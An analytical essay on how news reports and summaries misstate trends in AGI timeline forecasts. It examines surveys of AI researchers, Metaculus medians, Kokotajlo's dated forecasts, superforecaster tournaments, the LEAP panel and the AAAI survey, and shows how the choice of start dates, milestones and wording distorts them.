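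Researchers changed their forecasts much less for nearer events. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, and the predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. The date by which researchers gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do all tasks moved from 2029 to 2027. A sceptic could also compare with 2016 and report that researchers had since pushed back 15 of the 18 specific predictions they made that year.

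The paper's abstract compares 2023 only with 2022. That is forgivable, because the abstract names both years, and Grace and colleagues point out in the results that the all-tasks date had moved by only one year in the previous six years. 80,000 Hours is a little less precise. The first point in its summary is that "every group shortened their estimates in recent years", but for AI researchers the article reports only the change from 2022 to 2023.

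Todd quotes a round more recent than the 2023 survey, from December 2024, with over 1,000 respondents. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Anyone describing a trend in researchers' opinions now also needs that round's all-tasks and all-occupations dates.

### "From 50 years to five years"

According to a graph caption in the 80,000 Hours review, the mean Metaculus estimate for AGI "has plummeted from 50 years to five years" in four years. The caption doesn't name the Metaculus question, but the article later describes a four-part definition that includes robotics, which fits the general question.

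The caption calls the estimate a mean, while the text gives the starting point as "a median of 50 years away". The text is almost certainly right, since Metaculus displays medians. 80,000 Hours most likely used "mean" loosely for the forecasters' combined view. The slip could mislead someone who extended the comparison, because switching from a mean to a median would make AGI look closer even if the forecast hadn't changed.

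Counting in "years away" can also mislead, because that number falls as time passes. Someone who gives a median of 2035 in both 2025 and 2030 has not changed her forecast, but a journalist could truthfully report that AGI has gone from ten years away to five.

The 80,000 Hours figures come apart like this:

| | 2020 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years away | 50 | 5 | 45 fewer |
| Date | 2070 | 2029 | 41 years earlier |
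| Time passing | | | 4 years |

So forecasters had brought the date forward by about four decades, and passing time accounted for only four years of the drop. When the revision is smaller, passing time can account for most of the drop. The all-tasks median in the AI Impacts survey fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022, and six years of that seven-year drop were the time between the surveys.

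Stating a forecast in years away can also understate how much later it has moved. 80,000 Hours later updated its article with figures from February 2026, when the 25% date for AGI was 2029 and the median was 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before. But the median had gone from about six years away to about seven, so it would have seemed to move by only one year.

80,000 Hours kept the caption when it added these figures. Since "in four years" has no starting date, someone reading in 2026 would naturally count back to 2022 and think AGI was five years away when the text put it at seven. A summary table at the end of the article still gives the old 25% date of 2027, though it labels the figure "January 2025".

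The article is otherwise candid about the forecast's weaknesses. The caption warns of problems with the definition and claims only that the graph reflects "a broader pattern of declining estimates". The text mentions the recent rise straight after the fall. It also notes that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI, and the summary at the top warns that none of the forecasts seem especially reliable. These caveats give fair notice to anyone who reads the whole article, but not to someone who sees only the graph and its caption. Other writers have since copied the 50-year figure without the caveats.

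A fuller list of medians for the general question shows how much depends on the dates:

| Reading | Median |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| 2023 | 2039 |
| Early 2025 | 4 April 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | August 2032 |
| About June 2026 | February 2033 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 15 April 2030 |

About three-quarters of the fall had already happened by 2023. The 2020 figure also comes from the question's first five months, when it presumably had far fewer forecasters than it has now.

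Since early 2025, the median forecast has moved three years later and then back again. A writer who compared early 2025 with October 2025 would conclude that AGI was receding fast, while one who compared June 2026 with November would conclude that it was approaching even faster. The first and last forecast dates from that period differ by eleven days, so a third writer could report that nothing had changed in almost two years.

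### One forecaster's dates, 2018 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are unusually easy to follow because the AI Futures Project published a dated list of his medians in January 2026, after newspapers had compared his old modal year with later medians. Comparing only medians avoids that error but still leaves many possible starting points. The list below adds his later forecasts to the project's.

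| When he gave it | Median | What the forecast was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Machines equalling human intelligence |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | The same |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" |
| August 2021 and early 2022 | 2029 | AGI |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | AGI, or in one case the automation of 99% of remote jobs |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
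| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | AGI |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |

An editor who wanted to tell a particular story could find support for it in these forecasts. For the changes below, a year given without a month is counted as the middle of that year, which is also the AI Futures Project's practice.

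| Comparison | Change in AGI median | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to January 2025 | 43 years earlier | "Timelines collapse" |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | About 3½ years later | "Expert retreats" |
| January to April 2026 | About 1½ years earlier | "AGI rushes closer" |
| August 2021 to April 2026 | Almost none | "Expert unmoved" |

The first two headlines start from Kokotajlo's most extreme forecasts. The latest median he has ever given is 2070, so any comparison that starts there will show his forecast moving sharply earlier. As of January 2026, the earliest median he had given for AGI was 2027, so a comparison that started there could only show his forecast moving later or staying the same.

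The last comparison is the strangest. AGI went from about eight years away to about three, and nearly all of that was the calendar.

In 2025, Eli Lifland also pushed his median back by about three and a half years, and the Metaculus median moved later too. "Expert retreats" therefore describes 2025 fairly but is a poor guide to the period since 2018. The three changes also aren't independent evidence, since Lifland and Kokotajlo work together and Metaculus users can read what they publish.

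### When the milestone changes

Some of the apparent movement in Kokotajlo's list comes from changes in what he was forecasting. His median moved from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020 alone, but both dates are shaky. He never gave the 2050 date. The AI Futures Project inferred it from his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and inferred the 2070 date from an earlier 30% chance by 2040, marking each inference with a "maybe".

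The 2030 date was for the "point of no return", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes as the time when human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome. That point could come before or after AGI, so nobody can say how much of the 20-year difference was a change of mind.

Milestones are just as easy to mix up in the 2026 forecasts. In April, the AI Futures Project announced that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. His AGI median also moved about a year and a half earlier. Someone who compared January's AGI date of December 2030 with April's automated-coder date would see a shift of two and a half years, a year more than either forecast had moved.

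In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier. They also announced that they would now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had previously been unclear about this: their supporting documents implied that they allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but in practice some of them had assumed there would be none. Any of them who had allowed for a slowdown would get an earlier date just by dropping that allowance. The dates from before and after August therefore aren't strictly comparable, and the size of the effect is unknown.

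By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, which was at least a year earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast in August. They also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. They usually call that milestone AGI, but the estimate isn't Kokotajlo's own median, so it can't simply be added to the end of his list.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) (roughly, "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), compares only the August and November forecasts. Its comparison of those two is sound, since it keeps to one milestone, dates both forecasts and mentions the condition about slowdowns. But it leaves out that the forecasts moved later in 2025, so a reader could easily conclude that they had been moving steadily earlier.

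The page's one-line description also contains the mistaken claim that the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had moved five months earlier. The figure refers to AI's acceleration of research, which was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI had sped up research progress by a factor of 1.7 by early November 2026, a speed-up that the scenario had implied for about April 2027. The article explains this correctly further down.

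Mowshowitz wrote the following week that the AI 2027 team's timelines had "shrunk dramatically", which was true of the period since August. He was writing for people who follow the subject closely, and he also set out several events that "timelines" can refer to, so his readers were less likely to be misled than someone who saw only the phrase.

### Does a run of revisions predict the next one?

People who write about collapsing timelines could reply that the overall direction is obvious. Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus forecasters all expect AGI decades sooner than they did around 2020, and a reader who hears about every fluctuation may miss that. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts also supports this view. If most forecasters keep underestimating progress, they will have to keep revising in the same direction, so their past revisions are a reason to expect more. Mowshowitz similarly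 complains that people should have made many of November's revisions months earlier.

This is a good argument for telling readers about the long fall, but a weaker one for assuming it will continue. A careful forecaster who expects that next year she will raise her probability of AGI by 2035 should raise it now. Any later revision should therefore come from something she didn't expect, which could move her estimate in either direction. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April announcement "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

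Revisions may also reflect new methods. The team's December 2025 model gave later dates than its predecessor. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to lower estimates of how far AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, which was a change of judgement about how AI progress works. April's shift had mixed causes. New AI models had done well on METR's measure of how long a programming task AI can complete, and METR had also revised the measure itself. Kokotajlo then shortened his estimate of the doubling time for those task lengths from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one.

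A forecast can move later just because time passes without AGI arriving. The imaginary forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then and she learns nothing else, the 12 percentage points she gave to 2027 and 2028 drop out, leaving 88. Her new median is the date by which she originally gave AGI a 56% chance of arriving (the lost 12 plus half of 88). That is the end of 2038, three years later than her old median. A newspaper could report that she had pushed AGI back by three years, although she had only ruled out two years in which she already thought it unlikely.

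Forecasters who predict AGI in 2027 often move their forecast to a later year as 2027 approaches. This is a real change in their forecast, but it doesn't mean that AI has progressed more slowly than they expected.

### What a fair statement of change needs

The first requirement is to compare answers to the same question, with the same milestone, the same point on the distribution and the same conditions. If any of these changed during the period, the writer should say so beside the figures, because readers otherwise can't tell whether forecasters changed their minds or the definition changed. Dates are also safer to give than "years away".

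The second is to give all the readings in the period, which is often easy. "The all-tasks median was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023" takes one line and shows readers that most of the change came at the end. When there are too many readings to list, as with a Metaculus forecast that can move every day, a writer can take the reading from the same date each year and add the earliest and latest medians in between. It is best to choose the date before looking at the figures.

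The third is a reason for the starting date. "Since the last survey" is a good reason for a news report, as long as the report doesn't call the result a trend. "Since ChatGPT came out" suits an article about how ChatGPT affected expert opinion. For someone asking how far the AI 2027 authors have changed their minds since publication, April 2025 is the natural starting date. Between then and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about one year later. Starting in January 2025 would have added another year to the shift, and a writer who preferred that date would have to explain why.

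## Choosing who counts as an expert

In late 2026, a newspaper could truthfully report that experts expect AGI before 2030, based on what AI company leaders say, or around 2050, based on the forecasts of most of the LEAP panel. Naming the group would limit the claim to its members, but writing only "experts" wrongly implies that knowledgeable people broadly agree.

Croxton's November 2026 headline attributes its date to "experts". Gettel (2026) writes in the abstract of *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* that artificial intelligence is "predicted by many experts to arrive by the end of this decade", presumably meaning AGI, since AI already exists. Many experts do predict this, but many others expect AGI in the 2040s or later.

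Sometimes the experts are a few individuals. In mid-November 2026, Mowshowitz collected the forecasts that people had revised after METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. These forecasts are for three different events, and the people who made them weren't sampled from any defined group. Prominent people who have just changed their minds are more likely to appear in a round-up than people whose views haven't changed since last year.

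### The groups side by side

80,000 Hours compares several groups by their 25% dates, so it at least uses the same point on each group's distribution. The table adds more recent figures for Metaculus and LEAP.

| Group | When asked | 25% date | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 | AGI, usually undefined |
| Metaculus users, general question | Autumn 2026 | March 2028 | A system that passes four tests, including assembling a model car |
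| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | A system that passes a demanding Turing test |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | About 2032 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2039, if before 2100 | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2048 | A system that passes four tests, none of them physical |

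The company leaders' date is the least reliable, because nobody surveyed them. 80,000 Hours inferred it from remarks like that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said AGI "could come as early as 2026" without giving a probability (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*).

The other dates aren't strictly comparable either, since the groups were forecasting different events and answered up to four years apart. A gap between two groups' forecasts is evidence about the groups only if both answered the same question at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked experts and superforecasters the same AGI question, in 2022 and 2026, and the group that gave the earlier date in 2022 gave the later one in 2026.

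### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. They discussed their forecasts in teams, and the organizers offered rewards for accuracy and for good written reasons. One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests. Three were much like those in Metaculus's general question (conversation, exam questions and programming), but the fourth was the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of the model car. Another question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the median answers:

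| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a system that passes the tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Number who answered | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Chance that he does by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Number who answered | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

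The superforecasters' date was therefore 14 years later than the AI experts'. But each median is one person's answer, the fifth of nine or the third of five, so one different volunteer could have moved either date a long way. The larger group of experts gave the same date, 2046, which is mildly reassuring, although that group includes the nine AI experts as well as specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons and disease.

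Over the four months of discussion, the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have been better at recognizing good arguments, or quicker to follow one another.

The definition of AGI affected the forecasts more than the choice of group did. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave 13% and the 23 AI experts gave 20%. Both figures were far below the 50% chance that the superforecasters had given to a system passing the tests by 2060, and the experts to one passing them by 2046. A sceptic and an enthusiast could each find a suitable number from the same group of people.

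### A result from before ChatGPT

The tournament's forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The updated 80,000 Hours review still uses their result for its entry on superforecasters. The review warns that the forecasts predate ChatGPT and that some of the same people's predictions about computing power have already proved wrong, but a reader who remembers only the summary table will think superforecasters expect AGI much later than everyone else. The result also suits anyone who wants to cite a late date, because it comes from people with a famous forecasting record.

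By spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters' median forecast for AGI was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The claim that superforecasters are more sceptical than experts was accurate in 2022 but is now out of date.

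It would be just as wrong to report that superforecasters have moved their AGI date from 2060 to 2047. LEAP's definition is broader than the tournament's four tests, and its dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert in LEAP put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying this by the conditional forecast gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with even odds is probably in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because multiplying medians isn't the same as combining each person's answers. Still, a writer who drops "if before 2100" from the LEAP date makes AGI look several years closer than the panel thinks it is.

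### Access, money and self-selection

Company leaders know things that outsiders don't. In August 2026, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that November. Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR's report before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

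One answer is that the companies have a reason to exaggerate. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that they had made big investments that "have to pay off". But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, which would be an unusual way to promote AI. Kersting had already suggested in 2025 that warnings of danger can be marketing, since they imply that only the company can be trusted with its product.

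He may be right about some companies. But if promises and warnings are both marketing, nothing a company says could be evidence against the theory. A financial motive is a good reason to check the leaders' forecasts against other people's, but it doesn't show how wrong those forecasts are.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, gave Barfield a more innocent explanation for the gap between companies and universities. People who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies that use them. Presumably some of those who doubt the methods stay in academia, so neither group is a neutral sample of people who understand AI.

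Forecasters select themselves too. As 80,000 Hours notes, Samotsvety's members share Metaculus users' unusual interest in AI. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030. Less than three months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The two groups were forecasting different events, and ChatGPT came out between the forecasts, but these differences probably don't explain all of the 30-point gap. "Superforecasters think" is therefore nearly as ambiguous as "experts think". Samotsvety's members may be better informed because of their interest in AI, or they may have become interested because they already expected a lot from it.

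The argument for counting published AI researchers as experts is that they understand the technology and most of them don't work on building AGI. But as 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish good papers on one type of algorithm without being any good at predicting the whole field. Superforecasters are skilled at turning evidence into probabilities, but they may not know which evidence about AI matters.

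### Who has been right so far

Each group has a plausible excuse for its errors, so it helps to look at what they got wrong. In October 2026, Todd reviewed the previous 18 months using formal forecasts from LEAP, other surveys and public statements. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster.

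| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
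| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row shows the most embarrassing error by any group, since the researchers were off by 28 years on a question about their own subject. Todd also did badly on this question, as he gave a 7% chance of the event happening by the end of 2027.

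Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they said. If the same rule held for AGI, their "two to five years" would mean two to 15 years, which is too wide a range to help much.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, makes the leaders' record look much worse. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including three about 2025 by Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Much of the contrast with Todd comes from the method. The scorecard counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd considers how late it was. The scorecard also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

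Results from the 2022 tournament support Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI did better than both groups expected on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given these outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, the experts had given a chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

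But "almost everyone" overstates how many people underestimated progress. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecasts were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one big miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Several months after the survey, Todd predicted only 32% on FrontierMath, even though his forecast gave AI an extra year to improve, and he was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel.

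The verdict also depends on which predictions someone scores. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published an analysis of Metaculus forecasts, which found that users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Todd's list is mostly benchmarks and revenue, which have risen very fast. He notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the more cautious groups would not score worse on those predictions.

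Todd also had a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he published his own misses alongside everyone else's, and most of the outcomes are easy to check.

### From benchmarks to AGI

A group that has been right about benchmarks for 18 months could still be wrong about AGI, partly because experts may simply expect a lot from their own field. In the tournament, the experts' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate. The optimism about technology that hurt experts' carbon capture forecasts made them look good on AI, but it would make their AI forecasts less accurate if progress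 slowed.

The institute also checked whether the people who did best on short-term questions shared a view of the long-term risks from AI and other threats. They didn't, and the correlations were all close to zero. The test was about risks, not AGI dates, but it is the nearest thing to direct evidence on whether accurate short-term forecasters agree about the distant future.

Benchmarks are also easier to reach than AGI. A benchmark has a fixed set of problems with known answers, while most definitions of AGI require AI to do nearly everything, including work that nobody has found a way to measure. Someone who underestimated AI's maths scores could still be right that the last 10% of office work will take decades to automate.

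Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd thinks he had corrected his two main errors by the end of 2025, and the LEAP superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress in 2022, now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts do. If the superforecasters have already corrected their bias, adjusting their AGI date for it would correct the same error twice.

The scores justify some change in how much weight each group's forecasts get. They make it harder to dismiss company leaders because of their financial interest alone, or to treat superforecasters' late dates as the sober choice. But a reader can't use them to decide whether to believe 2028 or 2050.

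### "The people who should really know"

An older dispute shows how a sceptic can use the word "experts". In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He was answering Bostrom, whose book relied partly on surveys of AI researchers. Etzioni said he had asked "the people who should really know".

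AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that in March 2016 the AAAI sent one question to 193 of its fellows and received 80 replies. Fellowship honours people who have made major contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The question defined superintelligence, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

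Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that basis, 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was too far off to foresee.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about one, and Etzioni's article left out that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

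They also point out that people can expect superintelligence to arrive late and still worry about it. Russell chose "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Bostrom thought the dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival. Both men were worried about superintelligence, but Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither saw it as a threat.

They add that Etzioni could equally well have chosen the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That would also have overstated the result, because experts who chose a period weren't necessarily certain. "Three in four AI experts expect superintelligence" would have been accurate, and most readers would have found it much less comforting.

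Bostrom's surveys had included people attending a conference on AGI, who were likely to expect it early, so it was reasonable for Etzioni to poll AAAI fellows as a check. The poll was much weaker on dates, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000. One fellow commented that it would take "centuries most likely", but we can't tell from the poll how many agreed.

In a published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that his article offered unique data but didn't address the complaint that he had never asked about a threat.

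BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that about 25% of those surveyed thought superintelligence would never happen and "92% thought that it was beyond the foreseeable horizon". The 92% includes the 25%. The quoted description was Etzioni's, and the fellows had not seen it when they answered.

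## Quoting the answer to a different question

Etzioni's percentages were right, but he used answers about when superintelligence would arrive to settle whether it was a threat. Reports of newer surveys often have the same fault.

A writer who quotes the forecast for Metaculus's weak question as a date for AGI is at least choosing between two questions that forecasters answered, but one who changes the question may be reporting an opinion that no survey has measured.

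Strictly speaking, most of these reports are inaccurate rather than selective, but the mistake is easy to miss. A fact-checker who looks up "76%" in the source will find it next to a similar-sounding question. Some writers quote the original question word for word and then draw a conclusion about a different question.

### "Scaling up current AI approaches"

In March 2025, AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers, including Etzioni and his critic Stuart Russell, had worked on it since the previous summer. Of the 475 people who answered the society's survey, 67% worked or studied mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, so calling the respondents "475 AI experts" is a slight overstatement.

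The much-quoted 76% is the share of respondents who thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling up means building bigger versions of existing systems, with more data and computing power. The question did not specify a date by which AGI might arrive.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 people either, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If 55% also answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 200 people, or 42% of all respondents. The chapter on embodied AI includes a caution about this self-selection.

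The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, soon reworded the result by replacing "current AI approaches" with "language models", although the article itself correctly refers to "scaling existing AI systems". The change is fairly harmless because language models are one of the current approaches, so anyone who doubts that all of them together will scale to AGI should also doubt that language models will. Survey answers don't always follow such logic, as the gap between answers about all tasks and all occupations shows. The headline also suggests that researchers have more faith in some other existing method, which the question didn't test.

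Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* changes the meaning more, because a path can be incomplete without being wrong. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel thought current systems were poor at long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked humanlike memory for events. A researcher could believe that AGI needs all these things and still expect companies to reach it by adding them to today's models. Gizmodo also attributes the view to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, which merges the panel of 24 with the people who answered the survey.

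In the TechSpot article *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, zohaibahd describes scaling as "adding more computing power and data", which is reasonable. But the article applies the 76% to all 475 respondents, and its title calls scaling a "losing strategy", a judgement they weren't asked to make. A company could fail to reach AGI by scaling and still make a lot of money from the systems it built along the way.

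RTInsights also covered the same survey, under the headline *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. In the survey, 70% of respondents opposed pausing AGI research until safety mechanisms were in place, but people can support research without expecting it to succeed.

### From a method to a date

Other writers used the result as evidence about when AGI will arrive. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, argues in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) that policymakers shouldn't organize AI policy around AGI. The essay ran in Tech Policy Press, an online publication where he is a fellow. Under the heading "AGI is Unlikely in the Near Term", he quotes AAAI's sentence about the 76% in full, including the phrase about scaling. He adds that the limitations of transformers, the design behind most language models, suggest AGI is "hardly right around the corner".

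His quotation is accurate, but to get from "this method probably won't work" to "AGI isn't near", he also has to assume that nobody will soon find a method that does. The AAAI respondents may have believed that too, but the 76% figure doesn't show that they did.

Suppose a respondent gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI, and expects it to take no more than ten years if it works. If scaling isn't enough, she thinks there are even odds that someone will find the missing idea and use it to build AGI in the same ten years. Her overall chance of AGI within ten years is then 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. She can truthfully call scaling "unlikely" to yield AGI and still think AGI will probably arrive in that time. Another respondent might expect scaling to work, but not until 2060, because the power stations and chip factories will take decades to build.

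Salvaggio's title was probably true anyway. When he wrote it, the best-known survey that had asked researchers for dates was the AI Impacts survey, which gave a median of 2047 for AI being able to do all tasks. That would have been much better evidence for his title, though he would then have had to address the survey's estimate of a 10% chance by 2027.

He also cites the finding that 77% of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. He takes this as apparent agreement with his view that AGI distracts from better-defined goals. Some respondents may well agree with him, but a researcher who thought AGI was close and dangerous would have an even stronger reason to give the same answer.

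Most of the essay doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. Salvaggio argues, for example, that people mean such different things by AGI that it makes a poor goal for research. That would be just as true if AGI were two years away, so he could have left out the claim about timing without weakening the essay much.

The New York Times filled in the missing step. Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* excerpts the Times article of the same name, which reported AAAI's result in words close to the original. According to the newspaper, many scientists think AGI needs a new idea, which "could arrive tomorrow", but the industry would then need years to develop it. This is an argument about timing that readers can judge, though "years" could mean three or thirty. The survey supports only the part about needing something new.

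The AAAI result is evidence against the claim that AI researchers broadly agree that AGI only needs more computing power. It is also a mild reason to expect AGI later than a forecaster who relies entirely on scaling does, but it can't show how much later.

The result gets harder to use as it ages because "current" refers to the approaches respondents knew by early 2025. Someone who writes in late 2026 that most researchers doubt "current approaches" will lead to AGI is applying the answers to methods that some respondents had never seen when they gave them. Adding "as of early 2025" would fix this.

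### A share of the panel reported as a chance

The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler substitution in its own report on LEAP. In the panel's first survey, in summer 2025, the institute described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it can handle nearly all of those that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and it can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel.

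The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030. It plans to put that choice to the panel in December 2030 and score the forecasts against the result. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, as published on 10 November 2025, reported the result as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. A footnote instead said the question asked for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The actual question, in an appendix on page 104, asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario.

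A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* explained the difference with an election. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, depending on how uncertain the prediction is. Similarly, we can't infer how likely rapid progress is from a forecast that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".

To get from a chance to a share, a panel member has to guess how colleagues will vote in each possible future. Here are three imaginary members who all arrive at 23%:

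| | Chance of rapid progress | Share who choose "rapid" if it happens | Share who choose it if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 20% | 5% + 18% = 23% |
| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 5% | 20% + 3% = 23% |

Ben multiplies 10% by 50% to get 5%, then 90% by 20% to get 18%, and adds them to get 23%. Chloe thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Ben does, but she gives the same answer because she expects fewer colleagues to choose it when it hasn't happened. Only Ana's answer equals her own probability of rapid progress, because she expects the whole panel to recognize it if it happens and nobody to think it happened if it doesn't.

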